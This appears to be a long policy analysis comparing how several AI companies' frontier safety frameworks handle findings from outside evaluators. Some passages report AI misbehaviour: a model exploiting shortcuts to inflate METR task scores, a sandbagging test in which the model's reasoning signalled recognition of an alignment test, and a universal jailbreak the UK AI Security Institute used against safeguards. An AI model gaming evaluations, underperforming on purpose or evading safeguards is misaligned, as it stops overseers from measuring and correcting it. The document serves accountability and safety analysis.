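In 2023 OpenAI expected third parties to audit its work, as MediaNama reported. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework has no such general expectation. Its list of key changes includes a lower priority for the safety drills planned in 2023 but doesn't mention the audits. Section 5.2 instead has three clauses, each covering a different kind of outside help.

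The first is about testing a model's abilities. If OpenAI deems that a deployment warrants deeper testing in a Tracked Category, then "when available and feasible", it "will work with third-parties to independently evaluate models". This commits OpenAI only if it decides that deeper testing is warranted, finds an available evaluator, and judges the work feasible. It could judge the work infeasible because no secure laboratory exists for an experiment, or because the launch is a week away. OpenAI does not have to record which condition failed, so outsiders cannot tell whether it lacked evaluators or time.

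This clause also covers only the three Tracked Categories. Deliberately underperforming on tests and undermining safeguards are "Research Categories", which OpenAI studies but does not consider ready for full tracking. Evaluators such as Apollo Research specialise in testing for these behaviours. Their findings could still matter at a later step, because one "potential response" OpenAI lists is that the case for a High model's safeguards should hold up even if the model tends to undermine them.

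The second clause covers stress testing, in which outsiders try to defeat the safeguards. OpenAI will work with third parties if it deems that a deployment "warrants third party stress testing" and if high-quality testing is available. This is close to circular, since OpenAI promises outside testing when it has decided that such testing is warranted. OpenAI adds that it "may" seek this testing "in particular" for models over a High threshold. The clause doesn't require testing at that threshold, though it would be a natural trigger, and has no stronger rule for Critical models.

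Under the third clause, the advisory group "may opt" to get independent expert opinion on the evidence it receives. This resembles an external review of a company's reasoning more than a test of the model. It is the only one of the three clauses that specifies who receives the result and when. Any expert opinions "will form part of the analysis" presented to the group before it decides.

OpenAI limits the weight of these opinions. It notes that the experts may not know much about AI and that their input will be "one part of the holistic evidence that SAG reviews". "Holistic" means that SAG, the advisory group, weighs all the evidence together, with no fixed weight for any part. Suppose a virologist reads the test results and advises that they understate how much the model would help a beginner. The group has to consider her opinion, but it could find the automated scores more convincing.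 It does not need to rebut her argument, ask a second virologist or tell her what it decided.

There is a reasonable case for weighing evidence this way. A virologist may know how hard a laboratory step is without knowing how a model behaves over a long conversation, and a rule that let any one expert block a release would give a lot of power to whoever chose the experts. However, the group could keep its discretion and still be required to explain why it disagreed with an expert. OpenAI partly provides for this by promising to document the reports made to the group and the group's decision and reasoning. That internal record might show what the group decided about the virologist's finding, if the group chose to discuss it. Employees can request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, but the framework doesn't give the virologist that right.

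The public is even less likely to learn of her warning. For major deployments, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, its capability results, its reasons for deploying and any other context that was "decisive in the decision to deploy". A warning that the company overruled was not decisive, so OpenAI could publish everything on this list and leave the warning out.

If OpenAI wants to relax its safeguards because a competitor has released a dangerous model without comparable protections, the framework requires it to rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's. The framework requires less openness when OpenAI rejects an outside finding, though adding a similar rule for that case would not have been a major change.

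### Evidence that safeguards are failing

The framework comes closest to requiring OpenAI to act on unfavourable evidence at the end of its section on whether safeguards are sufficient. If OpenAI finds "reasonable evidence that our safeguards are not working as expected", it will "validate the information being received and review the sufficiency of our safeguards". OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) summarises this as "an ongoing commitment to reassess safeguards if new evidence emerges".

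This promise is stronger than the clauses in section 5.2 in three ways. It has no exception for cost or feasibility, it can apply after a release, and it covers evidence from any source. If an evaluator, a customer or an anonymous researcher sends OpenAI a working attack on a biology filter, the company has to check the report and then reconsider whether its safeguards are good enough.

OpenAI still decides whether the evidence is "reasonable", and it promises only to validate and review. It gives no deadline for either step and does not commit to repairing the safeguard, restricting the model in the meantime, or telling the person who reported the problem what it concluded. The rule that High models must have sufficient safeguards before deployment implies that a negative review should lead to some change, but the framework does not specify what happens to a model already in use. In urgent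 cases, OpenAI can ask the advisory group to fast-track a report, but it is not required to do so.

The promise covers only safeguards, so it does not help an outsider who finds that a model is more capable than OpenAI thought. Suppose OpenAI judged a model to be below the High threshold and released it without special protections. If an evaluator then showed that the model had crossed the threshold, the promise would not apply, because there was no safeguard to fail. The evaluator could rely only on OpenAI's statement that it will "reassess our evaluations as needed".

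OpenAI makes firmer commitments about computer security, which includes protecting its models from theft. For High models, it "will require" third-party auditors to validate its security controls regularly. It will also correct known vulnerabilities, and periodically share audit findings and "remediation efforts" within the company and summarise them for the public. Section 5.2 lacks similar commitments to get outside assessment regardless of OpenAI's view of each release, fix problems and give some public account of the results. This difference may exist because security auditing is an older field with established standards and many qualified firms. But OpenAI could apply the duties to repair and report to tests of its filters today, since they do not depend on an advanced science of evaluation.

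### The framework written for regulators

OpenAI (2026) introduced the *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026, writing that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and that the new document applies the relevant parts to specific legal duties. The *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's published framework under California's SB 53 and the public summary of the framework it keeps under the EU code of practice.

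The Frontier Governance Framework covers less extreme harms than the Preparedness Framework. The older framework covers harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while the newer one includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The newer framework also adds harmful manipulation and loss of control, meaning the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. An evaluator's finding that a model can deceive its overseers therefore fits more easily under the newer framework, although OpenAI calls most of its risk levels for loss of control exploratory.

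The Frontier Governance Framework's section on external experts has three sentences, each qualified by "may". OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from experts and other stakeholders to help assess risks or judge whether safeguards are sufficient. That input "may include" independent evaluators, stress testing for models near or at a new risk level, and opinions for the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI "may also rely on" commissioned reports, public research and discussions. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI "will" work with third parties once its conditions are satisfied, and the advisory group will see any expert opinion it has asked for, but the new section contains neither promise.

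OpenAI writes that it takes third-party evaluations "into account" when it decides whether a model has reached a threshold. The same passage says that OpenAI has treated some models as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. It took the same approach in August 2026, when it said that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level for Astra and introduced stricter security controls. This practice could give outside findings more force, because an evaluator would only need to raise a serious doubt, which is much easier than proving that a model is dangerous. But OpenAI describes the practice as something it has done, and does not commit to it as a rule.

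After testing a model and adding safeguards, OpenAI decides whether to accept the remaining (residual) risk. It considers how likely and how large the harm could be, with a margin for safety. If the risk is too high, OpenAI does not deploy the model without further safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, the company documents a justification, including foreseeable conditions under which it "may no longer hold". Recommendations from the advisory group and external experts inform the justification, "as available and appropriate".

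This written justification could be useful to outsiders. For example, OpenAI might accept a model's biological risk on the condition that no single method of attack defeats its filter across a wide range of questions. If a tester later found such a method, the justification would give OpenAI a reason to reopen the decision. But the tester might never see that condition, because OpenAI doesn't promise to publish the justification in full, and the phrase "as appropriate" lets it exclude outside experts from the process.

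For models under the EU's AI Act, OpenAI also commits to complete a new risk assessment and update its report on the model "as appropriate" if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting a risk has been "materially undermined". This goes further than its promise to review failing safeguards, because it also covers evidence that a model is more capable than the company believed. OpenAI's examples are further training that changes a model's abilities, new uses that increase the risk, and a serious incident. The list doesn't include outside evaluation, but it is illustrative, and a convincing test result could qualify.

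OpenAI follows a more definite process for an outside finding if it classifies the finding as a possible safety incident. Reports can come from users, regulators or the press, and OpenAI's response plan covers incidents discovered by "both internal and external actors". The company assesses each incident's severity, investigates the cause and takes steps towards a longer-term solution. It may also hold a retrospective to deal with "open action items". However, a tester's demonstration that an attack could work may not count as an incident, because nobody has yet used the attack to do harm.

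The remediation plan has the firmest wording in the document. At least once every 12 months, OpenAI assesses whether the framework is adequate. If it identifies "any instances of non-adherence" under the EU code, or measures it needs to take to keep adhering, it "will draft and implement a remediation plan". Unlike the promise about failing safeguards, this one requires a repair as well as a review. But OpenAI limits it to the EU code, identifies the lapses itself, and sets no deadline for the repair. The plan also covers only departures from the rules, so it would not apply if OpenAI followed every procedure but reached a conclusion that an outside expert thought was wrong.

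OpenAI made firmer commitments about documentation in its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote for regulators. It must justify the risks it accepts, update its reports on models in Europe and remedy its lapses under the EU code. It must also publish material changes to the framework, with its reasons, within 30 days. But its duties to involve outside evaluators became optional, probably because a regulator can hold a company to what it writes in a compliance document. That gives the company's lawyers good reason to write "may" wherever the law does not clearly require "will". The Preparedness Framework remains in use and its somewhat stronger clauses still apply, but only as the company's own policy.

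### When an outside result deserves trust

OpenAI published its playbook on third-party evaluations the day after it introduced the new framework. In it, OpenAI asks evaluators to make clear what claim a test supports and what evidence shows that the result is valid. The claim might be that a model has a certain ability, that a safeguard resists a certain attack, or that one model performs better than another. A result that is sound evidence for one of these claims may be misleading for another.

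Modern models use tools, keep track of long tasks and recover from mistakes. How well they do so depends partly on the "harness", the software that gives the model instructions, tools and memory. A harness that saves the model's progress and retries failed steps may let it finish a task that it never completes in a simpler harness. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on long cybersecurity exercises when the harness condensed earlier work so that the important details stayed available.

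A model's score also depends on how many tokens, the small units of text it processes, the test allows. When the UK AI Security Institute raised the limit in a cybersecurity evaluation from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still improving at the highest limit. OpenAI concludes that evaluators should report such a score as only a lower bound on the model's ability.

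When comparing models, evaluators should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same, even if this understates each model's best performance. When testing safeguards, they should use the strongest attack that a realistic adversary could mount, as the UK institute did with GPT-5.5. Its experts found a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeated the safeguards across all the malicious cybersecurity requests OpenAI had supplied, and built a custom harness that applied it automatically throughout long tasks. With simpler prompting, they could have missed how serious the weakness was. OpenAI also warns that testers with an unrealistically large budget could exaggerate a problem.

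Evaluators should then check for other distortions. A model may have seen the answers in training, refuse a task it could have completed, or fail because the task is faulty. It may also cheat. METR at first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours, but lowered the estimate to about 6 hours after human reviewers excluded successes the model had achieved by exploiting shortcuts.

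A model might also underperform on purpose. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for this by suggesting that high scores could lead OpenAI to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. The model still answered almost every question correctly. However, in 52% of these cases its written reasoning contained moderate or stronger signs that it recognised an alignment test, compared with none in the control cases. It may therefore have answered correctly because it suspected it was being tested.

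These standards are sensible, and they give OpenAI legitimate grounds for rejecting a finding based on an unrealistic attack or a broken task. But under the playbook, only evaluators are expected to show their work. OpenAI does not commit to identifying the flaw when it discounts a result, or to taking any particular action when a result meets every standard.

Evaluators also need OpenAI's help to meet the standards. OpenAI says it is sharing advice on how to get a model's best performance, and that it provides the model's written reasoning where evaluators need it to check for deception. If OpenAI withheld either, it could weaken a finding and then fairly criticise the evaluation as incomplete. The playbook also does not settle how outsiders should evaluate misalignment, a model's tendency to act against its developers' intentions. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*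 reports that OpenAI has since agreed to let four organisations study aspects of misalignment and related safeguards from inside the company. In September 2026 OpenAI added principles for outside assessors, including time to fix problems before findings are published, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026).

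## Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind, the Google division that develops the Gemini models, has published four versions of its *Frontier Safety Framework* since May 2024. The latest is version 3.1 (Google DeepMind, 2026), dated 17 April 2026. Rijo (2026) reported in *Google raises security to level 2+* that it was still the newest version on 23 September, and Google does not appear to have replaced it since.

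Google allows for outside evidence at most stages of its process but does not commit to obtaining any. The framework has no provisions for replying to an outside evaluator, recording a decision on a finding, or checking that Google has fixed a problem.

### Thresholds and response plans

Google calls its main capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels. To set one, it works out how a model could contribute to severe harm and identifies the minimum abilities the model would need. A model reaches one of the five levels if it:

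- gives people with low to medium resources enough extra help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks to add to the expected harm on a severe scale;
- gives enough extra help with high-impact cyberattacks to do the same;
- can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as a likely result (Google calls this level exploratory);
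- has sped up AI development so much that progress is substantially faster than its historical rate;
- can fully automate the work of any team at Google that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost.

Version 3.1 added two lower thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, for significant but not severe harm. One covers CBRN attacks, and the other covers "stealth and situational awareness". A model reaches the second when it understands its circumstances and evades basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out a serious loss of human control.

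Google assesses a new frontier model against these levels before first releasing it outside the company. It relies mainly on "early warning evaluations", which test for specific dangerous scenarios. It also sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level, because a model might reach that level before the next assessment.

When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level, analyses the risk and draws up a response plan. Most plans will consist mainly of stronger safeguards and better protection against theft. But if Google judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may include changing the alert threshold.

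If a model reaches a critical level, Google also writes a safety case, an argument that it has reduced the risk of severe harm to an acceptable level.

### Where outsiders come in

The table lists the passages that mention outside experts, evaluations, research or governments. Google decides whether each condition is met, and none of the passages specifies which person or body at Google makes that decision.

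| Stage | Google's wording | Duty or option | What outside input could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The framework as a whole | "Where required or appropriate, involve external parties to help inform and guide the approach" | Option, unless something else requires it | Not specified |
| Identifying risks | Takes into account "relevant external research" | Described as a practice | Which dangers Google tests for |
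| Comparing a model with a tracked level | "involving internal and external experts as needed" | Option | The threshold judgement |
| Further analysis of a model's abilities | "reviewing model-independent information, external evaluations, and post-market monitoring as appropriate" | Option | The threshold judgement |
| Development and release in general | "Where appropriate, we may engage relevant external actors, including governments" | Option | Google's "practices", with no particular decision mentioned |
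| After a model reaches an alert threshold | "involving internal and external experts as needed" | The assessment is a duty, outside experts are an option | The threshold judgement and the response plan |
| Informing governments | "we aim to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities" | Aim | Nothing, because the information flows outwards |
| Informing other organisations | "may also consider disclosing information to other external organizations" | Option | Nothing, for the same reason |

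"Required" in the first passage presumably refers to legal and similar obligations, such as Google's duties under the EU code of practice. The framework itself doesn't require Google to involve outsiders when a model reaches a threshold.

Google was more specific about outside testing in an earlier document, a 2025 report to the OECD. It wrote that it "may use additional external evaluators to test a model for relevant capabilities" if it needed another signal of how close the model was to a critical level. That testing was also optional, but Google could satisfy the current wording about "reviewing" external evaluations by reading a published study, without giving anyone access to an unreleased model.

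An outside finding would matter most when Google is deciding whether a model has reached an alert threshold. Suppose a biosecurity laboratory reports that a new Gemini model helps beginners through a laboratory step that Google's own tests suggested was beyond them. Google can consider the report, because its alert thresholds "may draw on" expert assessments and other sources as well as test results. If the report convinces Google that the model has reached the threshold, the company has to analyse the risk and prepare a response plan. If Google isn't convinced, it has no further duty and need not tell the laboratory why.

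Google might also accept that the model has reached the alert threshold but decide that the threshold was too low. That could be a sound decision, since a test can turn out to be easier than the real task. But a company that raises a threshold after its model reaches it could benefit from outside review, and consulting outside experts is optional here too.

Outside evaluators are at a greater disadvantage with the two thresholds for automated AI research. Google expects that nobody else will put significantly more effort into this work than it does, so it may use information about its own progress as well as tests. This is reasonable because a model's effect on research is easier to see inside the company that uses it. But an outside evaluator would need the same internal information to challenge the result, and the framework does not promise access to it.

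An outsider may also find a problem in an updated version of a model that Google has already assessed. Google counts versions as the same model if their abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. It repeats the full assessment only if the new version is materially more capable and Google believes the increase could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. An evaluator who found a dangerous new ability would therefore have to convince Google that the change met both conditions before Google would repeat the assessment.

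### Findings about safeguards

Google tests its safeguards and assesses how much risk remains, using methods such as automated evaluations and red-teaming. It may also offer bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws. The framework doesn't require anyone outside the company to do any of the testing.

For misuse risks, Google may consider the abilities and safeguards of other publicly available models, which lets it make the same "marginal risk" argument as Anthropic. Google could therefore judge the remaining risk acceptable even after an outside tester breaks a Gemini safeguard. Unlike Anthropic, Google requires no extra approval when a case depends heavily on this argument.

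After releasing a model, Google "may" update its risk assessments, safety cases and safeguards in response to monitoring, including information about incidents. This is weaker than OpenAI's promise to act on evidence of failing safeguards. Google does commit to sending any material update to a safety case for internal review, so an outside finding that led to such an update would reach a decision-maker.

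Google comes closest to promising action on test results when it discusses computer security. Its infrastructure undergoes assessments, including penetration tests, in which people try to break in, and Google writes that the infrastructure "is continually improved based on these results". Google does not say whether outsiders carry out these tests, and it makes no similar statement about evaluations of its models.

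### The unnamed decision-makers

The framework does not identify who approves a response plan. "The appropriate governance function" must find the remaining risk acceptable before a model that has reached a tracked or critical level is released outside the company. For the thresholds on AI research and misalignment, the same rule applies to high-risk internal uses, such as building security infrastructure. The governance function can also let Google skip the full assessment for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers.

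Google doesn't explain who sits on this body, or whether it is one body or several. The framework also doesn't say that the body's members see outside findings. They receive the assessment of the remaining risk and, for a critical level, the safety case. The staff who write these documents could include an evaluator's objection, but the framework doesn't require them to.

The governance section is a single paragraph in which Google describes its internal structure as "well-established and comprehensive", with clearly allocated responsibilities and escalation procedures, but does not name a committee or an officer. A newsletter analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the new tracked levels and stronger security but called this section thin. It also concluded that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited external accountability. Google has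 a Responsibility and Safety Council, which Google DeepMind (2025) described in a December post, but the framework does not mention it.

Google reviews the framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think that the framework's adequacy, or Google's adherence to it, has been "materially undermined". Outside criticism might count as such grounds. The review can draw on research, evaluation results and information from industry forums "as necessary". Afterwards, Google "may" update its thresholds or methods, and "appropriate corporate governance bodies" then review the result. The framework does not call for an outside auditor, though it predates the White House accord that Google signed in September 2026.

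### What Google tells governments and the public

Google aims to inform government authorities if a model reaches a critical level and poses "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". The information may include evaluation results and plans for safeguards, subject to confidentiality and commercial considerations. Google DeepMind (2025) announced nearly the same aim with version 2.0 in February 2025. The condition is narrow because it excludes models that have reached a critical level but have adequate safeguards.

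Separate agreements give governments a more direct role. In May 2026, CAISI, the US government's testing body, signed an agreement with Google DeepMind that provides for pre-release evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The framework, published a month earlier, has no rule on whether a release must wait for a government result or who at Google would receive an unfavourable one.

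The framework also does not commit Google to publishing test results, whether its own or an outsider's. Google does publish model cards, which briefly describe a model and its evaluation, and longer safety reports for some models.

### Outside testing of the Gemini models

In a December 2025 post announcing an expanded partnership with the UK AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode as outside testers of its models, including Gemini 3. Readers can use these names to look for the testers' own accounts, but the names do not show what the testers found or what Google did about it.

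Google announced a more capable model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a general section called "Independent External Safety Testing", a section on work with other third parties, and a section on external testing for CBRN risks. The first and third are each about a page long, while Google's own assessment of whether Argon had reached the critical level for CBRN risks is about five pages. A page can fit a summary of outside results, but not the tasks, conditions and scores a reader would need to check them.

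Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* quotes Google as saying it could not rule out that Argon, without safeguards, was "approaching" the critical levels for cyberattacks and biological information and the tracked level for stealth. The framework requires a safety case only once a model has reached a critical level. Argon is therefore an important test case, because an outside result showing whether it had reached one could have changed what Google had to do.

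Google wrote that it had introduced safeguards "in response to these capability changes", but in that passage it did not attribute any particular safeguard to an outside finding. Similarly, in the model card for *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, a smaller model, Google DeepMind writes that it has "recently strengthened the mitigations across Frontier Safety", but does not explain there what prompted the change.

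Google promised to use outside feedback on Argon. In a statement quoted in The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new AI model*, the company said it was taking part in the US government's voluntary pre-release access process and would gather feedback from early testers "as we iterate on guardrails". The first users were trusted cybersecurity defenders, whose feedback could lead to improvements before the wider release. Google did not promise in the statement to publish the feedback or report what changed.

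Google announced its next model, Gemini 4 Carbon, about two weeks after making Argon widely available. Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier* reported that selected cybersecurity experts would get Carbon first and, citing Google's internal tests, that it makes fewer unsupported statements. On 23 November, Google DeepMind's *Model cards* listed a card for Argon but none for Carbon.

### Criticism of Google's disclosures

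Critics have mostly objected that Google publishes too little about its safety testing in general, and publishes it too late, which also limits what the public learns about outside tests. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, apparently breaking promises it had made to the US government and at the Seoul summit. A Google DeepMind spokesperson responded that the model had undergone "pre-release testing". When the card appeared, an AI governance expert called it meagre and worrisome. Google then told Fortune that it would release a more complete safety report "once per model family".

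The expert replied that Google might stop publishing separate results for versions adapted to particular tasks, such as coding or cybersecurity, even though these can behave very differently from the original model. The same concern applies to outside findings, because if a tester breaks a safeguard in one version and Google reports in full only on another, readers cannot tell whether the weakness remains.

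The 217-page Argon report is a much fuller disclosure than the one Fortune's expert criticised. Mowshowitz praised its length but was frustrated that he often could not tell what the scores meant. He also noted that Google, like OpenAI and Anthropic, increasingly runs many tests and then makes an overall judgement. He thought the three companies' practical decisions had been reasonable so far, but complained that "no one is willing to commit to anything".

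## The frameworks of Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon

By March 2025, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon had each published the framework they had promised at Seoul, though METR listed xAI's as a draft. Microsoft rewrote its framework in February 2026, Meta on 7 April and xAI on 30 June. Amazon still appears to use its original text from February 2025.

None of the four companies promises to respond to an outside evaluator or to have an outsider check whether it has followed its framework, though all four frameworks predate the September 2026 White House accord on outside auditors. The companies differ more on whether outsiders take part at all and who is told what they find. Microsoft commits to the most and xAI to the least.

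### Who calls in the evaluators at Microsoft

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) is separate from OpenAI's document of the same name. Microsoft first screens its most advanced models with benchmarks of general abilities, such as mathematical reasoning and software engineering. It does this at four points between pre-training and deployment, and at least every six months. Any model that shows frontier capabilities then gets a "deeper capability assessment", in which Microsoft rates it low, medium, high or critical for each dangerous ability.

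For this second assessment, Microsoft writes that "we engage qualified third parties to conduct evaluations" in ways that suit the model's risk profile. This is stronger than Google's "as needed", because Microsoft's qualification is mostly about how outsiders take part, not whether they do. Microsoft sometimes gives a third party access to the model through an API, but sometimes only asks it to review Microsoft's own testing. If Microsoft chose a review every time, it would satisfy the clause without any outsider testing the model.

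Microsoft's framework leaves the decision to involve outsiders to "internal experts who are independent from the model development team". OpenAI's and Google's frameworks do not require this separation. The separation is useful because the people building a model have the strongest reason to avoid a late and unwelcome test result. However, the experts are still Microsoft employees, and the framework gives them no criteria for the decision. They can presumably also decide against outside evaluation.

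Microsoft sends its documentation of the assessment, with a deployment recommendation, to the Executive Officers in charge of its AI governance programme or their delegates, who make the final decision. The documentation should include any concerns about whether each evaluation was valid, as well as third-party results, because these are part of the capability evaluation. But Microsoft doesn't commit to identifying which results came from third parties, so the decision-makers might see a single rating and never learn that a third party disagreed with it.

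The officers must also judge whether staff made a "good faith attempt to determine the ultimate capabilities of the model". If staff left out a third party's alarming result, the officers would have grounds to reject the recommendation, but only if they found out.

An outside finding that changes a model's rating can affect whether Microsoft deploys it. Microsoft will not deploy a model rated high or critical until safeguards bring the rating down to medium or low, and it will pause development and deployment if it cannot reduce the risk enough. But the ratings are qualitative. A model rates high for cyberattacks, for example, if it gives "meaningful uplift" to an attacker of low to medium skill, and a tester and Microsoft could disagree about whether the same result was meaningful. Microsoft has not yet set any levels for loss of control or harmful manipulation, so an evaluator who found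 a model deceiving its overseers would have no rating to challenge.

Outsiders can also raise concerns through Microsoft's reporting channels. If "we or others" identify a serious incident that may threaten public safety or national security, Microsoft investigates, applies fixes and reviews its procedures afterwards. It has no comparable process for an evaluator's finding that has not led to an incident. Microsoft's internal auditors and board oversee the framework and could check how staff handled such findings, but Microsoft doesn't list this among their tasks. It tells the public, "where applicable", how far third parties were involved, but doesn't promise to publish their conclusions.

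IT Brief UK reports that over the past year Microsoft worked on evaluation with government institutes in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Singapore, and set up a red-teaming alliance with 18 universities. A shortage of outside evaluators would therefore be a weak reason for Microsoft to leave them out.

### Amazon's named recipients

Under Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, the team that tests a model against the capability thresholds "will report" any result above a threshold to senior leadership, namely the senior vice-president for the model development team, the Chief Security Officer and legal counsel. Senior leaders must then approve the safeguards before deployment, and they review an evaluation of those safeguards when they decide whether to launch.

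Amazon's evaluation methods include red-teaming by outside firms, so an outside result that exceeded a threshold should reach all three recipients before launch. Anthropic also names the officers who receive outside feedback, but only for its periodic Risk Reports, whereas a single test result is enough to require a report at Amazon.

The rule doesn't cover results below a threshold, and Amazon's thresholds are high. The threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is reached only if a model would let a non-expert "reliably produce and deploy" such a weapon. Amazon's testers would not have to tell senior leadership if a red-teaming firm found that a model helped with half of the difficult steps, or if the firm warned that Amazon's tests were too easy. One of the three recipients also runs the team that built the model, although the Chief Security Officer provides some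 balance.

Amazon's commitment to outside testing is looser. It writes that "we work with specialized firms and academics to red-team our models" for risks that require expert knowledge. This describes a practice without specifying how much outside testing each model needs. In its submission to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, Amazon says it uses independent outside expertise "where appropriate". It also cautions that one evaluation usually won't be enough to decide whether a model has reached a threshold. That is reasonable, but it means Amazon's leaders could receive an alarming outside result and still conclude that the model was below the threshold.

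For problems found after release, Amazon describes procedures for "rapid remediation of reported AI safety incidents", including jailbreaks. It sets no deadline and does not commit to telling the person who reported a problem what action it took. Amazon also thanks METR for feedback on the framework itself but does not say what it changed as a result.

Amazon promised to revisit the framework at least once a year and update it as necessary. The document hasn't changed, and the text doesn't show whether Amazon reviewed it and decided no update was needed or didn't review it at all.

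### Meta's figures and public reports

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is the second version of a policy the company first published in February 2025. Meta involves external experts "where appropriate" in its risk assessments and evaluations, and "when appropriate" in red-teaming for cyber, chemical and biological risks. Its one firm statement, in a footnote, concerns the workshops in which Meta works out how a model could contribute to a catastrophe. For certain risks, these "will necessarily include working with government officials". Meta doesn't identify those risks there, and the officials help anticipate dangers rather than test a finished model.

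Meta gives outsiders unusually clear figures to check its conclusions against. The Future of Life Institute complained in July 2026 that companies' frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, but Meta's has several. In cybersecurity, Meta first tests a model on simple "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must exploit a flaw to find a hidden piece of text. If the model scores 75% or more in any category, with ten attempts allowed per challenge, Meta provisionally rates it high-risk for the planned kind of deployment. Meta won't go ahead with that deployment until it has tested the model on more realistic attacks.

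If Meta measured 60% in one category and an outside laboratory later got 80% from the same model, the laboratory could point to a specific threshold the model had crossed. It could also argue that Meta had not tested the model thoroughly enough, because Meta commits to testing for the upper limit of a model's abilities. Meta would still decide whether to accept the result, but would find it harder to dismiss than a general warning that the model seemed dangerous.

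Meta also gives an illustrative standard for safeguards. On BioTIER, a test of biological weapons requests, a model should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time against each attack in a typical set. An outside tester could compare results with these figures too, though Meta may change them.

A high-risk finding restricts Meta less than it did under the company's first framework. That version called for Meta to stop developing a model at the critical threshold and not to release one at the high threshold. Meta can now proceed in both cases if it has put sufficient safeguards in place and validated them. But an outsider now has to prove less to change a rating, because a model reaches the high threshold if it could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophic scenario. The old test was whether it would "uniquely enable" one.

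Meta does not say who receives external findings. The most likely recipient is the Director of Alignment and Risk, who is responsible for carrying out risk assessments under the Chief AI Officer. Meta is inconsistent about who approves a release. One passage allows either of them to approve it, while another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. Findings at any stage "might prompt discussions" in a central review involving senior decision-makers, but Meta does not specify which findings must go to that review.

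Meta announced its framework in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), together with a report on its Muse Spark model. It promises to publish a "preparedness report" for each major release, covering its evaluation results, its safeguards and its reasons for deploying the model. These reports will also describe the access Meta gave to internal and external evaluators, which should help readers judge how much an outside test could have found. Meta doesn't commit to saying where those evaluators disagreed with it.

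Meta will also update a report "promptly" if a change in circumstances materially alters its risk assessment. This rule could lead to a public correction after a convincing outside finding, but Meta decides whether the assessment has changed, and its examples of such changes in circumstances are a major incident and a wider release of the model. Anthropic has no equivalent duty to correct a Risk Report after a critical review.

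When Meta releases a model's weights, the files needed to run and modify it, outsiders can examine the model without the company's permission. Meta presents this as a benefit of openness, and it does allow much wider scrutiny, but only after the release.

Meta plans to give employees who raise concerns more follow-up than it gives outside evaluators. It is developing a protocol that would let staff report breaches of the framework or serious dangers, and receive regular updates on their report and "any steps taken to resolve the issue". Meta could easily extend this protocol to a small number of contracted evaluators.

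### What xAI took out

xAI published its current framework a few weeks before it took the name SpaceXAI. According to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026), the change followed from its acquisition by SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) replaced xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 30 December. The earlier version had a section on "public transparency and third-party review". The new one does not, and xAI removed most of the other references to outsiders as well.

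| Subject | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the steps at which safeguards could stop an attacker | Works with governments, "private testing firms", academics and others | "xAI works to identify such inhibiting steps", with no partners mentioned |
| Advice on chemical and biological weapons | Names SecureBio, NIST, RAND and EBRC as close collaborators | Names no collaborators |
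| Models' ability to carry out cyberattacks | Cites "independent third-party assessments" | Relies on benchmarks and other tests, with no outside assessor mentioned |
| Access to redacted information | "May" give unredacted versions to external red teams and government agencies | No equivalent |
| Checks on whether xAI follows the framework | "May publish" information about them | "Ongoing legal and compliance reviews", with no mention of publication |
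| Reports of possible incidents | Monitors public comments on X | Also accepts reports from "other third parties" |

xAI may still work with outsiders despite the deletions. Its promises on review and publication were optional, so it could have ignored them even before June. But the old text showed which organisations had advised the company and how it had used one set of outside findings.

In December, xAI wrote that the independent assessments put its models "below the offensive cyber abilities of a human professional". To prevent cyberattacks, it therefore relied on its "basic refusal policy", under which it trains and instructs models to decline clearly criminal requests. Companies rarely explain in their frameworks how an outside finding affected a decision, as xAI did here, though the finding supported lighter safeguards. By June, xAI was writing that frontier models could already give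 attackers meaningful help, and it listed filters and monitoring among its defences. It did not mention the earlier assessments or say whether newer ones had changed its view.

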